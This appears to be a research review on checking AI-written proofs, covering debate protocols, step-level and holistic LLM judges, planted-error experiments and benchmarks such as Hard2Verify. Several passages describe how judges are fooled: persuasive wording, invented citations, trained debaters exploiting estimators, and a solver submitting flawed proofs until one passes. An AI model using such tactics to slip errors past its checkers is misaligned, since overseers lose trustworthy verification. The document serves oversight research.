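Consider the argument with one false step in 100. The estimator can say that each step is 99% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, so the conclusion doesn't follow. These statements are consistent, which leaves the prover no gap to profit from. If it picks a step at random and bets that 99% is too low, it wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. It could do better only by knowing something about where the flaw is. (In practice the prover would have to split the argument in stages, because the computation allowed to the estimator in the proof grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split.)

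Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. First, if an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its splits are *stable*, a condition explained below, it gets at least a certain average payoff whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover strategy, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average payoff close to what its correct answers earn. Together, these results make answering truthfully the prover's best policy on nearly all questions.

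The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the prover may still win an individual debate with a false answer. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Nobody could run the training procedure it uses to construct one, because each step needs the true answers.

The two players must also know roughly the same things. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, Irving wrote that a much stronger prover could steer the argument in ways that the estimator can't defend against. A model that checks a stronger solver's work is in the same position as that estimator.

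### Why proofs are unstable

Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, with the errors related in any way at all. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two-thirds do. Overturning the majority requires errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones. If those errors fall at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A single error makes a 100-step proof fail. If that error is equally likely to be in any step, each step is wrong with probability 1/100, so ρ is 100.

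The prover cannot gain by making an unstable argument for a false claim, but it may also lose when it makes one for a true claim. Barnes wrote in the comments that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, and that stability rules out any proof in which every step has to be correct. The corrected definition allows such proofs, but the rewards that separate honest from dishonest play become so small that the debates take about as much work as checking every step.

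Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving had also shown that enough independent pieces of evidence make a stable argument possible. They noted that someone would have to judge whether the evidence was independent.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that language models trained on the game settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator, or into play that conveyed no information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an estimator that responds well to the prover, but it shows that ordinary training may not produce such an estimator.

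### The cost of finding one bad step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that drops the bets and the probabilities. One debater splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. The other doesn't have to identify which subclaim is false. It can either win the debate by showing that the split is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

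In the studies example, if a majority claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies listed as supporting it don't support it, so checking one at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. Suppose the claims form three levels, with 99 subclaims under each claim and the same sensitivity of 4 throughout. There are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

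The protocol covers the same stable arguments as before. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the human judge only for verdicts. For a 100-step proof, their bound means a checker needs at least 90 verdicts to be right 95% of the time about both sound and flawed proofs.

This is mildly encouraging for step-level verification, which already checks every step and where a hundred extra model calls are feasible. But the bound assumes that each verdict is true, so checking all 100 steps is not enough if the verifier can only guess at the decisive one.

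### Errors that no single step shows

Other errors are hard to catch even in a short argument written by an honest solver. Saldivar and Slivinski prove that in their own system, a verifier working from the record alone cannot detect an error if it leaves every recorded state unchanged and the stated reasons still permit every change between states, because the verifier receives the same text with or without the error. Their two examples are a misread problem and a term whose meaning shifts during the argument. They call these errors of interpretation, as opposed to errors of derivation.

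The table lists what might help with these and three other hard cases.

| Hard case | Finer steps | More context | Outside tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A source that the verifier can't consult | No | Only if it includes the source | Search, or a person with access |
| A step as hard as the original problem | Only if the solver can prove the pieces | Seldom | A program, if the step is a computation |
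| A misread problem | No | Yes, the original wording | Small test cases, or the person who set the problem |
| A term that changes meaning | No, and they may make it worse | Yes, the definition | A formal language |
| A missing case | Yes, if one step must state that the cases are complete | Yes, the full claim and all the cases | A program, if the possibilities are finite |

Suppose a step relies on "Lemma 4 of an unpublished manuscript". The verifier can check that the next line follows from the lemma as quoted, but not that the lemma is true or that the solver quoted it correctly. Research proofs also rely on conventions that no source states. Asking several models may not settle the matter, since they can all miss the same error. The sensible verdict is that the argument is sound if Lemma 4 holds, and whoever combines the verdicts has to state that condition with the conclusion.

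*STELLAR COLOSSEUM*, a system from Google Research, builds long proofs in sections (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026). A final reviewer reads the assembled proof and looks for conditional claims that later sections have treated as established.

A single step can also contain the whole difficulty of the problem. A solver may reduce a theorem to a lemma in nine easy steps and then write that the lemma "follows by a standard argument", even though the lemma is as hard to prove as the theorem. A verifier that checks whether the stated reason establishes the claim should reject this step even if the lemma is true, but one that accepts any step for which it finds no counterexample will pass it.

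Finer steps help here only if the solver has a proof to write out. Lin and colleagues' system divides a proof into sections only after the central lemma has a precise statement, a clear role and an expected route to a proof, though the lemma may still be difficult. Sometimes the solver can instead supply something easy to check. For example, finding a factor of a large number may take enormous effort, but checking it takes a single division.

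If the solver misreads a problem, every step may still be correct. Suppose a question asks how many ways there are to choose at most three of ten books, and the solver reads "at least three". The answer is 176, but the solver gets 968, which is correct for the misread question. Checking the arithmetic in more detail can't reveal this error. Theoria can catch it by checking the starting state against the problem, though Saldivar and Slivinski expect subtle misreadings to get through. Formal proofs have the same weakness, since a proof assistant doesn't check whether the statement it is given matches the original problem.

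No comparison will resolve ambiguous wording. In their debate experiments, Barnes and Christiano had a person answer questions about what the problem meant without seeing the debate. A verifier could use the same arrangement.

A change of meaning is harder to notice because it can happen between two steps that are both sound. Suppose someone shows that some chain of roads joins every town to every other, and concludes that the road network is "connected". Ten steps later, they infer from this that a driver can get from any town to any other, which doesn't follow if there are one-way streets. Each step is valid under its own definition of "connected", but the change is hard to see because both steps contain the same sentence, "the network is connected".

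A verifier that sees only the sentence "the network is connected" as a premise will pass the later step. Splitting the argument into smaller steps can make this more likely by moving the definition further from its use. The remedy is to supply the definition wherever the term appears, as Barkallah and colleagues' inherited premises can do if the rewriter records the definition. For debaters who shift their meaning, Barnes and Christiano instead proposed saving a copy of the model when it makes a statement and later asking the copy what it meant, without telling it how the debate had gone. A verifier could catch the same problem in a solver by asking two saved copies to define "connected" and comparing their answers.

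A proof can miss a case even when every step is correct. Suppose a proof about all real numbers x treats x > 0, then x < 0, and stops. Both parts are correct, so a verifier that checks each one finds no error, even though the proof never deals with x = 0. If the solver must add the final step "these cases cover every real number, so the claim holds", the gap becomes a false statement that a step-level verifier can catch. To judge that step, the verifier needs the original claim and the full list of cases.

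Lin and colleagues' final reviewer checks for the same gap, along with definitions that change during the proof, results used under the wrong assumptions, and a conclusion that doesn't match the original problem. It reads the problem and the whole proof as a single argument. This makes it a holistic judge used alongside the step checks, and fluent prose may bias its verdict.

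## Experiments with planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that researchers insert into an argument so they know the right verdict in advance. They can then vary one thing at a time, such as the tone of the prose or the question they ask the judge, and see how the verdicts change.

### What persuasive wording does to a judge

The simplest experiment changes only the prose around the mathematics. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six test sets, then added sentences meant to sway a grader. Fourteen language models, all now fairly old, scored the solutions from 0 to 5 with and without the additions. Persuasion raised average scores by up to 8%, and usually by far less. The scores GPT-4o gave as a grader fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of test set and type of persuasion.

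The persuasive sentences added at most a few tenths of a point. It is more worrying that wrong solutions scored high without them. GPT-4o gave these solutions average scores between 2.6 and 3.3 out of 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them between 3.9 and 4.4, though some of this may be fair partial credit.

Newer judges do much better, except when the wrong answer has invented citations. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which the wrong one had an advantage in style. In one set of 500 pairs, the wrong answer had invented citations and the right answer had none. In another, the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant, and in a third, the wrong answer had professional formatting and the right one was plain text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 79%, 99% and 98% of the time, respectively. Google's much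 smaller Gemma 4 26B did so 51%, 93% and 91% of the time.

Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the same pairs before the rewriting, so some of the failures could be due to hard questions. That is unlikely to explain most of Opus's failures, because the confidently worded pairs came from the same collection of questions and Opus got nearly all of those right. Adding a warning about false authority to the prompt also raised Opus's accuracy from 79% to 91%. Asking Opus to review its verdict afterwards raised it only to 84%. In these reviews, Opus typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its original verdict unbiased.

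Judges can also overreact to such cues. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared five judges from 2026 with two from 2024 on the same pairs of answers. They counted the verdicts each cue changed, beyond those that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. The newer judges reacted no less to emotional tone and invented citations, but mostly counted these cues against an answer.

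It matters which answer carries the cue. If researchers attach fake citations only to the worse answer, as Yin and colleagues did, a judge that distrusts all citations looks robust. Lukassen and colleagues also attached them to the better answer, where the same distrust led to wrong verdicts. It isn't clear why citations helped wrong answers in one study and hurt good ones in the other. The tasks did differ. Yin and colleagues used factual questions with one right answer, while Lukassen and colleagues tested citations on pairs of answers that differed in general quality. Lukassen and colleagues also acknowledge that distrusting an invented source may be good judgment.

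A solver's reasoning can be persuasive. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) asked LLM judges whether answers to factual questions were right, first showing them only the answer and then the reasoning as well. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and only 23% were right. The table converts the published figures into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

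| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning made the weak judge accept more answers, but it made the strongest judge so strict that it rejected almost half of the right ones. But when a better solver, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers, including the strong ones.

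Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning. Putting them at the start cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%, although 45% of the answers in that test were right. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which probably made them rely more on how smoothly the text read.

All four studies show that wording can move a holistic judge's verdict in either direction. None of them gave the same persuasive text to a step-level verifier, so they do not show whether checking each step separately would remove the effect.

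### Whether a justification helps the reader

People often read a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether this works. A rater first judges an answer alone, and then a rater judges it with its justification. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was correct. Their measure of *error verifiability* is

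v = ¼ (A + B + C + D),

where each letter stands for the share of one group that the rater judges correctly with the justification. Groups A and B contain the wrong answers, and C and D the right ones. A rater who accepts everything scores 0 on the first two and 1 on the others, so v is 0.5, however many of the answers are right.

In a small human study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition problems of medium difficulty. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is four judgments out of 152, which could easily be chance, but the study provides no evidence that the justifications helped.

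Three language models judged the same answers. When they had to judge without reasoning first, they were correct 55% of the time if they saw only the answer and 85% if they also saw the solver's justification. This difference is inflated because Zhu and colleagues had chosen half of the items from cases that the models misjudged when they saw only the answer. The models also reached 85% without the justification when they could write a few lines of reasoning before judging.

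Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Setting them out as numbered steps changed v by between −0.05 and +0.03 on two sets of maths problems, with no consistent benefit. In another rewrite, a model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and wrote any disagreements into the text. Unlike the change in layout, this added information that the original solution lacked, and it raised v by 0.02 to 0.08.

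Training can make errors harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues tested one open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, before and after preference training, which steers a model towards replies that people like. They examined the wrong answers to school-level maths problems that raters had accepted when they saw only the answer. With the justification, raters caught 72% of these before preference training and 60% after it. More accurate models also tended to have lower error verifiability, perhaps partly because strong models fail mainly on hard questions, where errors are difficult to see however the model writes.

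### How Theoria checks an answer

If numbering the steps is not enough, a checker may need the text to state what each step assumes. Theoria, Saldivar and Slivinski's system, tries to provide this by rewriting the argument as a series of states. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. A solver, which can search the web, writes an answer with its reasoning in ordinary prose.
2. A second model rewrites the reasoning as an initial state and a series of steps. The first line of each state holds what the problem asks for, which starts as "ANSWER = ?" and ends as the answer. If this model finds a false fact or an unjustified leap, it can reject the solution straight away.
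3. Specialised judges check the initial state and all the steps in parallel. They must list every objection as a separate numbered point.
4. A filter overrules purely pedantic rejections. One substantive objection is enough to uphold a rejection.
5. If a rejection stands, Theoria may add one standard convention as an explicit premise, provided that this fully answers the objection. It records the convention with the result.
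6. Otherwise the objections go back to the rewriting model, which can correct the steps or ask the solver for a new answer. After a limited number of attempts, Theoria declines the problem.

An answer that passes is *certified*. Theoria never returns an answer with a low score, so users don't have to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

Each judge has a task that matches the reason given for the step:

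| What the judge checks | What counts as acceptable | How the judge checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A citation | A real theorem, definition or law whose conditions hold in the current state | Confirms that it exists, that it applies, and that it supports the whole change |
| A computation | Arithmetic, algebra or a list of cases | Recomputes it from scratch and looks for hidden assumptions |
| A fact from the problem | Only what the problem states directly | Compares the step with the problem's text |
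| The initial state | The problem's own facts, with the answer still open | Compares every line with the problem's text |

Suppose a state contains x² = 3x, and the next step divides both sides by x to get x = 3. The reason given for the step is a computation, so a judge redoes it. Dividing by x requires x to be nonzero, which no line of the state establishes. The judge should reject the step, because x = 0 also solves the equation. The rewriting model could repair the proof by treating x = 0 as a separate case.

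### A known flaw in every proof

Saldivar and Slivinski first wrote 24 flawed proofs by hand. Theoria's judges caught all of them, and a holistic judge caught 22, missing two hidden premises.

The experiment used 95 generated proofs, each with one planted error, in 15 fields that included algebra, physics, biology, economics and computer science. GPT-5.5, with web search, checked the proofs under two conditions. As a holistic judge, it assessed the whole proof in one call, and as a step-level verifier, it took the specialised roles above and saw the states before and after each step.

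| Planted error | Number of proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by the holistic judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95%) | 19 (95%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

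The step-level judges caught 12 flawed proofs that the holistic judge missed, and the holistic judge caught one that they missed. Saldivar and Slivinski report a one-sided p-value of 0.0017 for this difference. The two-sided value is about 0.0034, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. At least nine of the 12 proofs had hidden premises.

Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern, reasoning that writing out the states reveals missing premises but doesn't make a wrong sum easier to see. The large advantage on hidden premises supports the prediction well, but the evidence for the rest of it is weaker. The holistic judge caught 41 of the 43 errors in the last three categories, so a better method could have caught at most two more. The advantage on invented citations rests on only two proofs.

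The step-level condition also introduced the new format, separate roles and many calls to the model all at once, while the holistic judge had a single call. Repeating the holistic check and rejecting the proof after any objection would show how much of the gap comes from the extra calls. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of repetition helps.

False rejections are also poorly measured. The larger test included 15 sound proofs, but Saldivar and Slivinski give no false rejection rate for them. In the smaller test, neither method ended up rejecting any of six sound proofs. Six is too few to rule out a high false rejection rate, since a checker that wrongly rejects a third of sound proofs would still pass all six about 9% of the time.

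### The same system on unaltered problems

Saldivar and Slivinski also ran Theoria on 185 problems from HLE-Verified, a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. The solutions contained no planted errors. A certified answer counted as correct if it matched the answer key.

For comparison, two holistic judges, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, gave every answer a confidence score. Saldivar and Slivinski took the 105 highest-scoring answers from each judge, to match the number Theoria certified. They also let Opus abstain when it was unsure.

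| Method | Answers certified | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solver with no checking | 185 | 155 (83.8%) |
| Theoria | 105 | 96 (91.4%) |
| Claude Opus, top 105 scores | 105 | 97 (92.4%) |
| GPT-5.5, top 105 scores | 105 | 98 (93.3%) |
| Claude Opus, free to abstain | 148 | 134 (90.5%) |

Theoria's certified answers were more reliable than the solver's answers as a whole, but no more reliable than the answers a holistic judge would have picked. The differences between the three methods at 105 answers are small enough to be easily explained by chance.

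Saldivar and Slivinski also report a more favourable figure for Theoria, 105 out of 105, which counts as correct every answer that differs from the key but is defensible. The votes of their own panel of four language models weaken the case for this figure. In both rounds, the panel sided with Theoria on two of the nine disputed answers and with the key on one, while six remained ambiguous. The holistic judges' errors got no such review, so 91.4% is the fairer figure for comparing Theoria with them.

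Theoria also declined many problems that the solver had answered correctly. It declined 22 of the 30 problems the solver got wrong and 58 of the 155 the solver got right. When Opus was free to abstain, it withheld about 16 wrong answers and 20 right ones, so Theoria stopped about six more wrong answers and 38 more right ones. Some of those right answers may have rested on flawed arguments, in which case declining was correct, but an answer key cannot show this.

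The results on the planted errors and on the unaltered problems are compatible, because the first test measures how often a judge detects a given kind of flaw when it is present, while the second also depends on which flaws the solver produces. Hidden premises made up a third of the planted errors and invented citations a fifth. If these shares were only 10% and 5% among real wrong answers, then with the detection rates in the earlier table, checking step by step would catch about 3 percentage points more of the errors, or about one of the solver's 30 wrong answers.

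Even the full advantage of 11.6 points would amount to only three or four of the 30, a difference that random variation could easily hide. The second test is therefore too small to show that the advantage vanishes on real problems. Better detection of hidden premises did not make answers visibly more reliable on this set, where many errors may have been wrong facts or misread questions.

The methods mostly made different mistakes. At least one of Theoria and Opus was wrong on 14 problems, but both were wrong on only two of them. For Theoria and GPT-5.5, the overlap was four of 11. Saldivar and Slivinski attribute this to the difference in method, but the overlap between the two holistic judges was also only four of 11. Changing the model may therefore reduce the overlap in errors about as much as changing the method.

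Combining the three methods helped. Of the 109 answers that at least two methods accepted, 102 were correct (93.6%). Of the 67 that all three accepted, 65 were correct (97.0%).

### Asking about a single altered step

Theoria's judges see a specially rewritten argument, whereas the judges in *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) check steps in ordinary mathematical prose. Mittal and Arike started with 450 solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which human labellers had approved every step. In each solution they chose a step from the middle and had a language model rewrite it so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed. One alteration changed "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

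In the first task, a judge saw the steps up to and including the altered one and decided whether that last step followed. In the second, the judge read the whole solution and had to name the faulty step or say there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: altered step rejected | Single step: original step rejected | Whole solution: some error reported | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: error reported in the original |
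| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 68% | 40% |

These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. All three separated flawed from sound work more clearly when they judged a single step than when they judged a whole solution. o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, rejected flawed work more often than sound work by 82 percentage points on single steps and 54 on whole solutions. When judging whole solutions, the models often reported an error but named the wrong step. Many of those reports were probably false alarms about solutions that happened to be flawed.

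This comparison overstates how well the single-step check would work in practice, because Mittal and Arike had already picked out the step that mattered, whereas a real verifier has to check every step. If o4-mini wrongly rejected 10.4% of sound steps independently, it would reject about 76% of sound 13-step solutions, more than the 40% it rejected when it read each solution whole. False rejections tend to cluster in the same solutions, so the true figure would be lower, but these judges would still need a filter for weak objections.

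The judges also accepted between 5% and 17% of the altered steps, even though each question concerned only one step. The altered steps that o4-mini accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught. It detected 93% of changed numbers but only 81% of moderate rewordings, which alter the sense of a sentence while keeping its topic. When it accepted a bad step, it tended to assert that the step "directly follows" without testing it. A narrow question therefore doesn't force a model to check the logic, and the model can still accept a bad step that sounds plausible, especially when there is no formula to recompute.

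Some of these acceptances may be defensible. In one example, Mittal and Arike's model replaced "5! = 120" with "4! = 24". The new statement is useless for the solution but true, so a verifier that checks only whether a step is valid could reasonably pass it. All three judges caught 80% of the alterations, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%.

In another experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted steps instead of altering them. They removed between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, while GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing. The reference ratings come from a model rather than people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the judges' higher ratings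 are consistent with the holistic judge's trouble with hidden premises, since a judge that reads only the remaining text tends not to notice what is missing.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

In most of these experiments, researchers asked a language model to write the error. A model that can leave out a necessary premise on request can recognize that the proof needs it, and a judge of similar ability probably can too. A solver that leaves out the same premise unprompted may be unable to identify it at all. If the judge cannot identify it either, writing out the states will not help. Experiments with planted errors therefore probably overstate detection rates for the mistakes that matter most.

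Planted errors also differ from real mistakes because the rest of the argument was written without them. C2-Faith leaves the later steps unchanged, so if a step is altered to subtract 19x instead of adding it, the next line still shows the result of adding it. A judge that reads the whole solution can notice the mismatch without checking the logic of the altered step. A solver that makes a real mistake usually builds on it. Tu and colleagues describe an answer about a music video that assigned the song to the wrong album at the start and then continued with a consistent and entirely plausible story.

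Finally, none of the solvers adapted to the checker. Saldivar and Slivinski note that they did not test Theoria against a solver optimised to fool its judges, and the persuasion studies used wording that did not change in response to the judge's verdicts. The step-level judges missed 5 of the 95 planted errors and the holistic judge missed 16. If each new flawed proof had the same independent chance of getting through, a solver that kept submitting them, even without adapting, would have about an even chance of getting one past the step-level judges within 13 attempts and past the holistic judge within four. A solver that learned from each rejection would probably need fewer.

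## Tests on real errors labelled by experts

Nobody knows in advance where a solver's own mistakes are, so to test checkers on them, people have to read the solutions and mark the wrong steps. This is much slower than planting errors, but the mistakes are the kind that occur in actual use. Most of these tests use competition mathematics, where the problems are hard and the markers can consult official solutions.

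### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

ProcessBench, released in 2024, tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there isn't one. The problems range from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists GPT-4o's balanced F1 as 79 on the school problems and between 51 and 54 on the two olympiad-level sets.

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to avoid two main weaknesses they saw in ProcessBench. ProcessBench's solutions came from fairly weak models, and only about 10% of its questions were open-ended, so a checker that had seen the answer in training could use it as a shortcut. For Hard2Verify, they took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution per problem without tools. After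 they discarded badly formatted solutions, 200 remained, with 1,860 steps in total. Almost four-fifths of the remaining solutions answer open-ended questions.

Specialists, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics, marked every step, and three rounds of reviewers checked the marks. The work took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution. The markers failed every step that rests on an earlier error, and any step that uses a result without stating it properly or showing that it applies. A step with a hidden premise therefore fails even if its conclusion is true.

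By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully sound. All three solvers tended to make errors after a few correct steps.

### Weak checkers accept nearly every step

The table shows balanced F1 for some of the 29 checkers that Pandit and colleagues tested. In the first task, the checker judges every step. In the second, it identifies the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench.

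| Checker | Judging every step | Naming the first wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama 3.3 had scored 58.0. The problems, the solvers and the marking standard all changed between the two tests, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Llama scored 2.5 because it accepted about 98% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones.

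The other weak models also tended to accept flawed steps. From the strongest checker to the weakest, the share of sound steps accepted rises towards 100% and the error detection rate falls towards zero. This order roughly matches how well the models solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need some problem-solving ability.

ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-ranking checker, accepted some flawed passages that read like finished mathematics, without mentioning the gaps in them. In one solution, Gemini showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude split a proof into cases and left one out.

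Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's step-level score from 61.5 to 74.6 and the smaller gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort runs of the smaller model made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues think this is because checking is sequential, so several hurried readings can't replace a careful one. Huang and colleagues' explanation, that the runs that spot an error are outvoted, also fits this result.

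### Asking for a verdict on every step

A checker can name the first wrong step, or it can judge every step and let a program pick the first rejected one. Pandit and colleagues compared prompts for these two methods on 23 models, and in both cases the model read the whole solution in a single call. Judging every step raised balanced F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

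Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging each step forces a closer reading, which helps only models that can check steps well. But the rates behind the scores, worked back from the published averages, point to a different explanation for these two models:

| Checker and prompt | Sound solutions accepted | First error correctly located |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first error only | 52% | 52% |
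| Gemini 2.5 Pro, every step | 81% | 51% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, first error only | 88% | 30% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, every step | 98% | 20% |

Both models became more lenient. This helped Gemini, which had been rejecting half of the sound solutions, and hurt Seed-OSS, which was already too lenient. Neither got better at locating errors. A prompt to "find the first error" may imply that there is one.

### Checking one's own work

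GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini also accepted more of its own sound steps (93%) than of GPT-5's (85%). All three models were best at finding errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions.

Pandit and colleagues found some evidence that models check steps better than they write them. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a checker that accepted every step would tie with the solver, since it would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that the solver got right.

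### Scores from 2026

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested newer models on Hard2Verify. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 at step level, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With the researchers' own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5).

The new prompt may explain why Gemini scored lower than version 2.5, which scored 83.1 with the original prompt, so the drop doesn't show that Gemini has become a worse checker. It asks for a list of specific defects instead of a verdict on every step. A checker that reports an error once, without listing the later steps that rest on it, loses marks under the strict labels. The score of gpt-oss-120B also fell, from 74.6 with the original prompt to about 69 with the new one. Opus's results fit this explanation too, since 82% of the steps it flagged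 were wrong but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics instead of competition problems. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. They separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The checkers were holistic judges, which read each proof whole and returned one verdict with an explanation. Another model then compared each explanation with the experts' notes.

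| Judge | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected with an explanation that matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an explanation that didn't match the experts'. Some of these explanations may identify real flaws that the experts didn't record, but many of the rejections were probably right for the wrong reasons. Scoring only the verdict counts those rejections as successes, even though a solver following the explanation would try to fix the wrong thing.

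These rates are lower than they would be on an ordinary sample of proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed easy cases by keeping mainly proofs on which repeated checks by a smaller model had disagreed. Even so, Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60% of the flawed proofs, so strong, recent models can also accept too many.

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs. In 74, the main problem was a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap, a circular argument, a false claim or a miscalculation. In another 25, the argument was incomplete or referred to earlier steps incorrectly. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle to examine an argument as a whole. But a leap or a false claim occurs at a particular step, so a step-level verifier might have caught some of these errors. Kong and colleagues did not test one on these proofs.

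The same model rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions, equivalent wordings or harmless notation as errors.

The study also partly supports the idea that checking requires solving ability. On 31 problems that 11 models both solved and checked, better solvers tended to reject more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). The correlation between solving ability and balanced F1 was only 0.21, partly because some strong solvers also rejected many sound proofs.

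### Rejecting a proof on any objection

Missed errors are the main weakness, so pessimistic aggregation is an obvious remedy. Huang and colleagues compared repeated checks of the whole proof with their two ways of splitting it. The first uses fixed chunks, and the second, which they call *progressive*, checks the whole proof, then halves, then quarters.

For each chunk, the model still receives the problem and the full proof, but is asked to look for errors only in that chunk. This is meant to focus the model's attention without removing context.

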